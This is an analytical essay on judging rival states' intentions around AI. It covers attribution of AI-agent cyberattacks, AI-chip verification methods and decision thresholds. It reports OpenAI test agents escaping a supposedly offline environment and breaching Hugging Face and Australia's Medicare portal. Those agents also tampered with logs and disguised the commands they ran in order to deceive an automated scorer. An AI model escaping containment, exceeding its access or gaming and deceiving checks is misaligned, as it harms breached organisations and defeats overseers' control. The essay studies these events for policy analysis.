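The second and third answers can differ greatly, as a case from 2025 shows. Hackers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Anthropic concluded "with high confidence" that the Chinese state had backed them. No independent agency had confirmed this, and China's embassy called it "unfounded speculation". If Anthropic was right, a Chinese group ran a system that an American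 company had built.

Anthropic also estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few high-level decisions. An almost entirely automated operation can therefore still be deliberate if one of those decisions was to attack.

Whether an AI agent's act was authorised may not have a yes-or-no answer. An engineer can approve a goal without approving every step the agent takes towards it. An engineer can also give the agent a loosely worded goal and weak barriers, which is careless but doesn't amount to ordering an attack.

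Uncertainty builds up from one question to the next. Suppose the analyst is 99% sure that a particular system attacked the water company and 99% sure that the data centre's owner built it. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the owner was also running it, rather than a customer or a thief. If the owner was, she thinks there is a 30% chance that its managers authorised the attack, and if they did, a 50% chance that they were preparing sabotage. Multiplying the five figures gives about a 12% chance that the managers authorised the attack to prepare for sabotage. A minister who hears only that she is "99% sure it was their system" could easily think that sabotage is far more likely.

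### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off many of their usual safeguards and placed the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI detected its agents' activity on 19 July, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, and concluded the next day that the agents had probably carried out the attack. For about four days, the public knew of a serious break-in at an important AI company, but nobody could say which system had done it.

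Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* considers how dangerous such an interval might be if the victim suspected a foreign government. It quotes Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit EleutherAI: "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare." If she is right, many observers would have inferred the attack's purpose just from who built the model.

Once OpenAI came forward, it was clear that the company had built and was running the system. It had authorised the test but not the intrusion. The agents' purpose took longer to establish. Rogoff's *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* quotes OpenAI's early account, in which the agents meant to "obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". But METR, which investigated with another research group, Redwood Research, reported in August that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly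 to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The investigators had far more evidence than a foreign government would normally get. According to AND Magazine, 1,206 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Even with those records, the account of the motive changed within weeks.

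Some of the agents' behaviour would have looked like proof of hostile intent if a human intruder had done it. They tampered with logs, and in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators reviewed, they made it appear that they were running one command while running another. The investigators found that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. An analyst who saw only the altered logs might reasonably have concluded that a spy was hiding from the victim.

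### Proving that nobody ordered it

In June, OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, and came close to private medical records. OpenAI found the breach in August and told the Australian government in September, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Sam Altman to complain, and Altman said the agents "took actions we did not intend".

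Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect Washington of attacking its health service. The choice of victims also supports Altman's explanation, because a hostile planner in the United States would probably not have picked an American AI platform and an ally's medical portal. Neither reason for accepting his explanation would apply if the next victim were a Chinese power company.

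In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2026, Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing could show the other that such an act was not a deliberate attack.

Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had described the same worry to Channel 4 News. She said that with less trust between the two countries, people would not know whether something was wrong with the model or the act was deliberate. Yang Song and Zhang Huyue write in *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI world war") that the two governments might learn restraint from repeated incidents, but that the uncertainty could also provoke retaliation or give cover to someone who attacked on purpose.

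Chinese officials may underestimate the chance that an AI agent's act was an accident if they have never dealt with a runaway agent at home. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough yet to face the kind of risk American companies were debating.

A warning sent before the victim has noticed anything is much better evidence of a rival's intentions than a denial issued after the victim complains. An attacker can issue a denial as easily as an innocent party can, but it usually wants to stay hidden and would lose that concealment by reporting itself.

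Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer notices an escaped agent within a few days 20% of the time, and that its government then warns the victim 80% of the time. The probability of a prompt warning after an accident is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. After a deliberate attack it might be 2%, since an attacker could occasionally send a warning to pass the attack off as an accident. A prompt warning is therefore 8 times as likely after an accident as after an attack. If the victim initially put the probability of an accident at 50%, a prompt warning would raise it to 89%.

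Silence would lower it only to 46%, because most accidents in this example produce no prompt warning either. The 20% figure may be too high. OpenAI took about two months to find the Medicare breach, and IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that AI companies often disclosed other escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A sender can't use an incident channel like the one Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 to warn about something it hasn't noticed.

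A government could also hand over the agent's instructions and messages. These would be useful if the other side could check them against records that neither the agent nor the government could alter, such as logs at an outside network provider. Without such a check, a guilty government could forge them. Even an innocent government might refuse to hand them over, since they could reveal which foreign systems its agents can get into.

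Yang and Zhang recall that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2015 that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. Security companies then recorded far fewer attacks by groups they traced to China. The drop could mean that Beijing kept its word, but analysts noted that it had begun before the agreement and might have reflected a reorganisation of China's military and cyber agencies. A fall in AI-driven attacks after a similar promise would be just as hard to interpret.

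### ARTEX: a Chinese tool that anyone could download

ARTEX is a program that directs AI agents to test computer networks for weaknesses and break into them. A Chinese engineer, Li Puhua, released it publicly in July 2026. It worked so well for attackers that by November the FBI had issued a warning about it.

Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), an article on a partisan site, relays the findings of the FBI, Microsoft and others. Li offered ARTEX for authorised security testing, and his employer, the security company ThreatBook, called it a personal project. He removed the public version on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then users had copied the project more than 12,000 times, and a commercial edition existed.

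ARTEX's known users have little in common. Microsoft attributed an October attack on a cloud backup service, which targeted hundreds of organisations, to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft also tracked a criminal group in Cambodia that used ARTEX against banks. Attackers using it in South Korea stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions.

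ARTEX has no AI model of its own and can work with American or Chinese ones. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' own machines. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went much further, telling CNBC that all AI attacks were coming from Chinese models. He also blamed a Chinese model for an Iranian attack on French supermarkets, but offered no evidence for that link. Even if he was right about the model, Iran would still have been the attacker.

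In late November the New York Times reported a possible intrusion into a platform that the CIA and other American intelligence agencies use to study public information. According to RBC-Ukraine's 25 November summary of the report, *Хакери могли зламати OSINT-платформу спецслужб США*, early signs pointed to China, but investigators had not identified the attackers and officials had not named a sponsor. The attackers might have used ARTEX, but RBC-Ukraine noted that this would not prove Beijing's involvement, since operators in many countries had access to the code.

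By 5 December, American officials thought hackers linked to China were the most likely culprits in a series of intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, according to LB.ua's *NYT* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Chinese Hackers Suspected of Breaches at CIA and FBI* reports that officials had become more confident over several days. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation as an attempt to smear China.

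The officials' growing confidence rested on the hackers' behavior, not on the nationality of the tool's developer. LB.ua reports that American specialists relied on the hours when the hackers were active and the kinds of networks they chose. Each clue is fairly weak alone. Working hours in Cambodia are only an hour behind Beijing's, so they barely distinguish a Chinese state group from Cambodian criminals. Criminals have little use for an intelligence platform, but other governments besides China's would value one, because analysts' searches can reveal which countries and people the CIA is watching.

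Invented figures show how the two clues can work together.

| | Chinese state group | Criminals in South-East Asia | Another state's spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior probability** | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **How probable are the hours?** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| **How probable are the targets?** | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| **Result from the hours alone** | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| **Result from the targets alone** | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
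| **Result from both** | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The hours are evidence mainly against other states, and the targets are evidence against criminals. Together they raise the probability of a Chinese state group to 80%. But another state's spies could work Beijing hours on purpose. If that raised the probability of seeing these hours from another state from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of a Chinese state group would fall back to 55%. Automation also makes the hours weaker evidence, because agents can keep working while their operators sleep.

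Microsoft's finding about Storm-0940 concerned a different intrusion. An analyst can use it to set a prior, since it shows that at least one group aligned with China has used ARTEX, but should not count it as a second identification of whoever entered the CIA's platform.

The purpose of the intrusions is unclear, as is their sponsor. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that it was uncertain how far the intruders got, or whether this differed from the opportunistic probing of earlier campaigns. Donald Trump treated it as ordinary espionage, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us." The Department of Agriculture's loan systems were disrupted, but some of the disruption came from the department making employees change their passwords in response, so it may not indicate sabotage.

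At about the same time, an internal network at the National Security Agency stopped working for several days. Jay Clayton, the head of American intelligence, said a failed software update was the likely cause, according to RBC-Ukraine. Someone who already suspected a Chinese campaign could easily have counted the outage as part of it because of the bias towards seeing central direction.

### The Chinese ship

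An analyst can also misjudge a rival because her own side's AI makes an error. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, produced using AI, that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

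The error began with intelligence about the ship's manifest from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst gave this to a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes such reports as ones that military decision-makers are used to trusting. Officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they looked more closely, shortly before the operation was due to start.

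CNN's account relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives the number of sources for some of the claims.

| Step | What CNN's sources described | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot** | It misidentified the cargo | Unnamed sources; CNN could not establish what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst used |
| **Formal report** | The analyst used AI to write it, and it circulated through the military | Unnamed sources |
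| **Decision to act** | The military moved towards intercepting the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| **Final preparations** | Armed personnel were getting ready to board, with aircraft in the air | Two unnamed sources |
| **Possible result** | The report "almost started a war" | One unnamed source's opinion |

Later accounts disagree about whether the analyst or the chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot a mixture of the two. According to Hindustan Times, the chatbot combined them. If the analyst chose the material, a poor selection may have contributed to the error.

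The basic story is credible because several people described the same sequence and CNN reported what it could not establish. The likely consequences are much more speculative. Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction, but that would have required China to respond with force and the two countries to escalate to nuclear war. A boarding could have caused a dangerous crisis without leading to nuclear war.

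The formal report was especially misleading because its format made it look more reliable than the chatbot's answer. Suppose officials think 2% of the ships they are watching carry weapons parts. An ordinary report identifies the parts on 90% of the ships that carry them and wrongly reports them on 1% of the ships that don't. If such a report says a ship is carrying weapons parts, officials should put the probability at about 65%. If the finding comes from a chatbot that detects the parts equally often but has a 10% false alarm rate, the probability should be only about 16%. An official who doesn't know the finding came from a chatbot will use 65%.

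A correct report would also have left most of the five questions open. A manifest might show who sent the cargo, but not whether anyone in the Chinese government knew about it.

Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that officials told CNN the government had no single standard for checking AI-produced information. Several sources also thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. This is their impression, but experiments have found a similar tendency among users in general. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. In a Princeton study, talking to a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, much as seeing only evidence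 for their existing beliefs would.

The analyst studying the doubled data centre is exposed to the same effect. If she asks a chatbot to find signs of military use at the site, it will probably find some. She should ask it to compare all three of her hypotheses. She should also check each fact against the original document and mark which parts of her report the chatbot wrote.

### Asking a model what a rival intends

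Officials may also ask a language model to judge a rival's intentions directly. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how models do this. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent and predicted its next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match what it had announced.

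At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. In 86%, an accident took at least one action further than the model had intended, so opponents regularly had to judge whether a move was accidental or planned.

The models were also hard to predict from their records. According to an account republished by Transcend, Claude built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it, while Gemini was deliberately unpredictable. GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every game without a deadline, so an opponent that had watched only those games would have expected it to stay peaceful. Under a deadline, it won most of its games and twice reached full strategic nuclear war.

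The experiment gives a reason to distrust a model's forecast when a rival's circumstances have just changed. It doesn't show that a model would misread a real government, because the models played only against each other, in a game they were trying to win, and developers have since released stronger models.

A model's advice may also depend on which countries it is about. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. All seven showed some bias between countries, and they often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The study measured the models' recommendations, not their explanations of a rival's behaviour, but an analyst can check those explanations for a similar bias. She can describe the doubled data centre to a model twice, changing only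 the name of the country, and ask what the site is for. If the answers differ by more than her knowledge of the two countries justifies, she should not use either as evidence.

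## What verification could settle and what it would leave open

Suppose the two governments agree to limit the training of very large AI models and to admit each other's inspectors. Under the agreement, the company with the doubled data centre declares that the cluster serves customers and trains nothing above the threshold. The analyst has spent months inferring what the chips might be doing. Inspectors could now check some of that directly, and her minister wants to know how much of the declaration they could confirm.

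### What a verifier has to establish

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say the verifier has to establish both that the company used its declared computing as it said it did and that nobody did large-scale computing without declaring it. By large-scale they mean roughly what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months.

A company could break the rules by lying in its declaration or by truthfully declaring something the agreement forbids. It could also do undeclared work, either at a site inspectors know about or at one they don't. A government that wants to cheat will probably choose whichever violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, the chance of catching a determined cheat is close to 30%, and better equipment at declared sites won't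 raise it.

### The six layers

The paper describes six largely independent methods, which it calls layers. Each could in principle achieve both goals, so using several would provide backup if one failed.

| Layer | What it records | What it depends on | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The code and data each chip used | Chips that their owner can't tamper with | Basic versions exist, but probably not secure enough against a state |
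| **Network taps** | Data passing between chips or servers | Devices that both sides have vetted; readable data | Needs new hardware and software |
| **Analog sensors** | Power use, heat, electromagnetic signals | Good estimates of what the declared work should produce; a secure place to repeat samples of it | Needs research and trusted equipment |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | What staff choose to disclose | Staff who know about a violation and feel safe reporting it | Could start soon |
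| **Interviews** | What staff reveal under questioning | Staff being unable to keep up a shared lie | Could start soon |
| **National intelligence** | What spies, intercepts and hacking uncover | Access that the rival is trying to prevent | Already in use |

Security features in chips would give the verifier the most detailed view. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data the job used. But the verifier would be trusting a device that the rival owns and may have designed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this kind of technology. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

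Network taps are separate devices, so engineers can design them for security and attach them to existing chips. A tap copies a random sample of the data moving through a cluster, and the verifier checks whether the declared work would have produced that data. Capturing everything the chips send each other would be harder, because manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips.

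Analog sensors are also separate from the chips, but a power meter alone shows little about what the chips are working on. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine sensors with a secure cluster that reruns random pieces of the declared work and checks the results. The verifier would then check whether all the declared work accounts for the power the site used. A large amount of undeclared work should leave some of that power unexplained.

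The remaining layers rely on large groups being hard to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. A whistleblower programme could offer staff anonymity, rewards and regular meetings with inspectors. In interviews, staff might reveal a violation without meaning to if their accounts conflict. Both methods become less useful if only a few trusted people know about a violation, or if AI takes over more of the research and fewer people are needed.

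National intelligence agencies can work without the rival's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from them. But other countries may be unable to check what a spy reports, so intelligence that convinces one government may not convince the rest.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the three methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

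Scher and Thiergart reach a similar judgement, but they organise the problem by what governments might want to know. One question is where the AI chips are, which inspectors could start answering immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Governments might also ask whether known chips are being used for a large training run, or whether the model in use is the one evaluators tested. Most methods for answering those questions need years of research, though Scher and Thiergart think closer access can often make up for missing technology. Closer access also reveals more to a rival, a trade-off that has blocked many arms-control agreements.

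One of their proposals suits the company's declaration particularly well. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer customers' questions. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. The company could still serve customers, but it would struggle to train a very large model efficiently. Inspectors would then need to check the cables and switches more than the computations the chips run.

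### Tests and designs from 2026

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports encouraging results from a very small test of analog sensors. The researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished between training, answering questions and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not encountered before.

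In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran a test closer to the company's declaration. Kimpson recorded the chip's supply current during permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching it to recognise training. The software caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with declared work on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, although the chip was idle for most of that time.

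An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation. The company may have made a mistake, or had a good reason to depart from its declaration.

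Kimpson used one chip and one small model. The analyst's site could hold 200,000 H100-equivalents. If each needed its own monitor and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, inspectors would get more than 20,000 false alarms an hour. That estimate rests on one false alarm, which is too few to establish a rate, but inspectors would clearly need a way to combine readings from many chips. They would also have to witness the recording of permitted work and make sure it covers every kind of work the company declares.

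Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising a type of work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest amount of hidden computing that a power reading would fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the same period. For Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst case was 116%, so a power reading alone might rule out almost nothing. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) When the verifier could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell as low as 5.9%.

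That is a great improvement, but 5.9% of a very large site is still a lot of computing. Suppose the agreement sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which an American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report their models. At full speed, 200,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, and 5.9% of that is about 1.8 × 10²⁶. So even after confirming that nearly all the site's capacity had gone to declared work, the verifier could not rule out a training run above the threshold. Ruling one out over 90 days would require a margin below about 3.2%. The 5.9% figure is deliberately pessimistic and comes from a different chip, so the calculation shows only how precise the method would need to be.

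A power meter for the whole site would be easier to install than one for every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm that training produces in a site's power use as chips work hard, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second. In simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They had no real data-centre measurements to test it on, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger it.

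In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a detailed design for a network tap, a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash of all the data passing through, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, but could later ask for some of the original data to be checked against them in a secure facility to see whether the company had changed anything.

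The verifier wouldn't need to check every record. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives about a 96% chance of catching the company. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but their paper only specifies the device and does not report building one. The device would record what entered and left a known site, but it could not find a hidden site or determine whether the declared work was allowed.

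### Finding undeclared sites

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that verification will fail first at finding hidden capacity. As dangerous models come to need less computing, inspectors have to look for smaller sites, which are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might talk.

Epoch AI's 2025 data covered 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that held about 15% of them, though its coverage has grown since, and had traced 15.7 million to specific companies. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. An unknown owner is weak evidence of a secret project, because most of those chips could be in ordinary use at companies that nobody has investigated.

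New chips should be easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If governments tracked every new AI chip from the factory, inspectors would only have to search for chips made before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten consider whether this is technically possible but don't assess whether the governments involved would agree to it.

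### What inspectors could confirm about the declaration

Most of the company's sentence is a mixture of things inspectors could check and things they could not.

| What the company declares | What inspectors could confirm | What they would not know |
|---|---|---|
| **The cluster is the one described** | How many chips it has and where they are, using visits and cameras available now | Whether the company also uses chips elsewhere |
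| **It serves customers** | That samples of the work ran as declared, once both sides trust a cluster to repeat them | What the customers do with the answers |
| **It trains nothing above the threshold** | That any undeclared work at the site was below a certain amount, if the sensors become precise enough | Whether a model below the threshold is dangerous |
| **All of this will continue** | What happened up to the last check | What the company will do next year |

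Confirming that a site serves paying customers would still leave the rival's intentions open, because the military can be a customer. Inspectors might confirm that every chip was processing requests from paying users, and the site could still be sorting intercepted messages for the military. The declaration would be true, and the agreement might not forbid the military work.

Other gaps would remain even if all the equipment worked. A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four each year, as some researchers estimate, then after two years a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that originally needed 1.6 × 10²⁷. Smaller runs are also difficult to verify, because the methods rely on samples and estimates, so a small violation can look like a measurement error. Baker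 and colleagues leave small-scale computing largely outside their proposals, partly to avoid intruding on people's ordinary computers.

Scher and Thiergart focus on the main training stage, but they note that later agreements may also need to cover further training and the use of finished models, since either could make a permitted model more capable. Tests of public products would also miss internal deployment. After each inspection, the company still has its chips and models and could use them for a new purpose.

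### The nuclear precedent

New START, the nuclear treaty in force between the United States and Russia from 2011 to February 2026, had a much more mature inspection system than anything available for AI. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year they exchanged data on the number and location of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and each could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which were covered to hide their design.

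These inspections confirmed the numbers and locations of weapons, but not what either government meant to do with them. The United States judged that Russia was complying with the treaty at the end of 2021, two months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The treaty was not designed to predict a conventional invasion, and the pandemic had halted inspections in 2020, so the invasion does not show that verification failed. But a minister who had taken Russia's compliance as evidence of peaceful intentions would have been wrong.

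The analyst should expect even less from counting chips, because a warhead is certainly a weapon and a chip may not be.

Even the warhead total was partly a convention, since the treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. A compute threshold is also a convention. Inspectors might prove that a model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but finding out whether it was safe would require testing it.

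Russia's past compliance with the New START treaty did not guarantee that inspections would continue. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following year, though it said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States could still watch Russian missile bases by satellite, but it could no longer count the warheads on a missile up close.

### Can anyone know a rival's intentions?

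Rosato doubts that great powers can know each other's intentions, and gives reasons why better inspections would not have solved this problem. Intentions exist in the minds of a few leaders, who often have good reason to hide them. Outsiders therefore look at indirect evidence, such as a state's political system, ideology, weapons, treaties and past behaviour. He argues that each is compatible with both peaceful and hostile intentions. A government might accept an arms limit because it wants peace, because it can't afford a race or because it hopes to slow its rival. Even if outsiders judge its intentions correctly today, a new leader or a change in the balance of power could make that judgement outdated.

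Glaser and Kydd, two of the scholars who disputed this argument, have developed theories in which states act on probabilities. A concession that a hostile state would be reluctant to make can therefore change a government's estimate of its rival without making the government certain. Kydd applies this reasoning to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, which would have hampered a leader who planned to expand by force. A sceptic can answer that the Soviet economy was failing and Gorbachev had to save money anyway. That weakens the evidence, but a hostile leader short of money might still have cut something else first.

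The analyst can estimate how much an inspection should change her mind. She starts from her estimate, made after the power supply doubled, of a 25% chance that the company is bidding for a decisive lead. The other figures are invented. The chance that the company did an undeclared large training run this quarter is 50% if it is making such a bid and 5% if it isn't. The inspectors would catch 80% of such runs and, to keep the example simple, never raise a false alarm.

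The probability of a hidden run before the inspection is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 16%. If the inspectors find nothing, it falls to about 4%. The probability that the company is seeking a decisive lead falls only from 25% to 17%, because a company with that aim might have trained nothing large this quarter or used another site. The inspection therefore removes most of the uncertainty about how the chips were used, but little of it about what the company wants.

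Agreeing to inspections can also be evidence that a government is complying now. If inspectors are likely to catch violations, a government that is already cheating has more to lose by letting them in than one that isn't. Agreeing is much weaker evidence about later plans, because a government that intends to comply for two years and then leave the agreement has almost as little to fear from inspectors as one that intends to comply forever.

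### What a verified limit adds

A verified limit can make a rival less dangerous even if its intentions remain unknown, because the limit restricts what a hostile plan could achieve and how quickly. How much protection it gives depends on what the agreement limits.

Suppose the company keeps all 200,000 H100-equivalents and agrees to use them only for serving customers. If it broke the agreement and used every chip to train one model at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven days. Even if the inspectors noticed on the first day, the other government would have less than a week to respond before the run passed the threshold.

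If the agreement instead limited the company to 20,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors could confirm that it had no others, the same run would take about 73 days. That limit would give the other government more than two months, whether the company had planned the violation for years or had just decided on it. The protection would shrink as training became more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of four in a year, the company could reach the same capability in about 18 days, and the two governments would have to negotiate a lower limit to restore the lost time.

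## Choosing a response while intent is still unclear

The analyst will never give the minister a probability of 0% or 100%. The minister still has to decide whether to restrict trade with the company, complain to its government, prepare a harsher measure or do nothing. How sure he should be before acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### How sure is sure enough

Let F be the cost of acting against a rival that turns out to be harmless, and L the loss from failing to act against a hostile one. If the probability of hostility is p, acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and holding back costs p × L. Acting is the cheaper choice when

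p > F / (F + L)

With F at 60 and L at 40, the threshold is 60%. The analyst's two estimates for the model released just before a summit fall on opposite sides of it. She put the probability of a deliberate message at 81% when she left out improvisation and at 39% when she included it. If a deliberate message counts as hostile, then at 81% the minister's average loss is 11.4 if he acts and 32.4 if he holds back, so he should act. At 39% those losses are 36.6 and 15.6, so he should hold back.

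If L were 400, the threshold would be 13% and he would act on either estimate, so her omission would make no difference. So when officials disagree about a probability, they should first check whether their figures fall on different sides of the threshold. If they don't, the time is better spent estimating F and L, which are usually guesses too. An official who dreads the rival can justify almost any action by setting L very high, unless someone asks whether F should also include the damage from a war.

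### What the rule leaves out

The formula assumes that acting against a hostile rival prevents the whole loss. If acting prevents only half, the benefit drops from 40 to 20 and the threshold rises to 75%. If it prevents only a quarter, the threshold rises to 86%, so even the estimate of 81% is too low to justify acting.

The minister can also wait. He might complain about the release date and watch whether the company avoids the next summit. Suppose this test is right 80% of the time. Starting from 39%, his average loss falls from 15.6 to about 10.4, so waiting is worthwhile if the loss from the delay is less than about 5. Waiting would be a poor choice if the rival could do irreversible damage in the meantime.

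Reversible steps have lower thresholds because they do less harm if the rival is innocent. For example, asking ministries to repair vulnerable software might cost 5 and prevent a quarter of the loss, which puts its threshold at 33%. If the probability of hostile intent is 39%, the decision-maker should make that request but not retaliate.

The formula's most serious omission is the rival's reaction. The minister's choice can itself make a rival hostile, as in a security dilemma, but the formula treats hostility as fixed. If punishing a harmless company has a 50% chance of turning its government hostile, with a further loss of 40, F rises to 80 and the threshold to 67%. But a government known to respond firmly may also deter hostile plans that it would never have detected.

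### Mutual assured AI malfunction

One proposal would make such discouragement the basis of relations between AI powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which any state that bids for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. It focuses on bids for superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a rival to notice the project and disable it before it succeeds.

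One argument holds that the builder's motives matter less. A state that loses control of a superintelligence endangers everyone, and a state that keeps control has every other state at its mercy, even if it started the project out of fear. A rival would want to stop the project either way. On this view, an analyst would not need to know why a company wants a decisive lead, but she would still have to establish that it is trying to get one.

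The paper sets out a ladder of responses that starts with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's weights or making chips fail more often. A state could then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, then to physical attacks, and then to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and that governments should keep it stable by making the ladder clear to each other, building data centres far from cities and accepting inspections.

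The decision rule gives each step its own threshold. In this example, with invented figures, the loss if a rival's bid succeeds is 1,000.

| Response | Cost if the rival is harmless | Share of the loss it prevents | Better than doing nothing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand an inspection** | 10 | 10% | 9% |
| **Covert sabotage** | 300 | 50% | 38% |
| **Missile strike on the data centre** | 3,000 | 80% | 79% |

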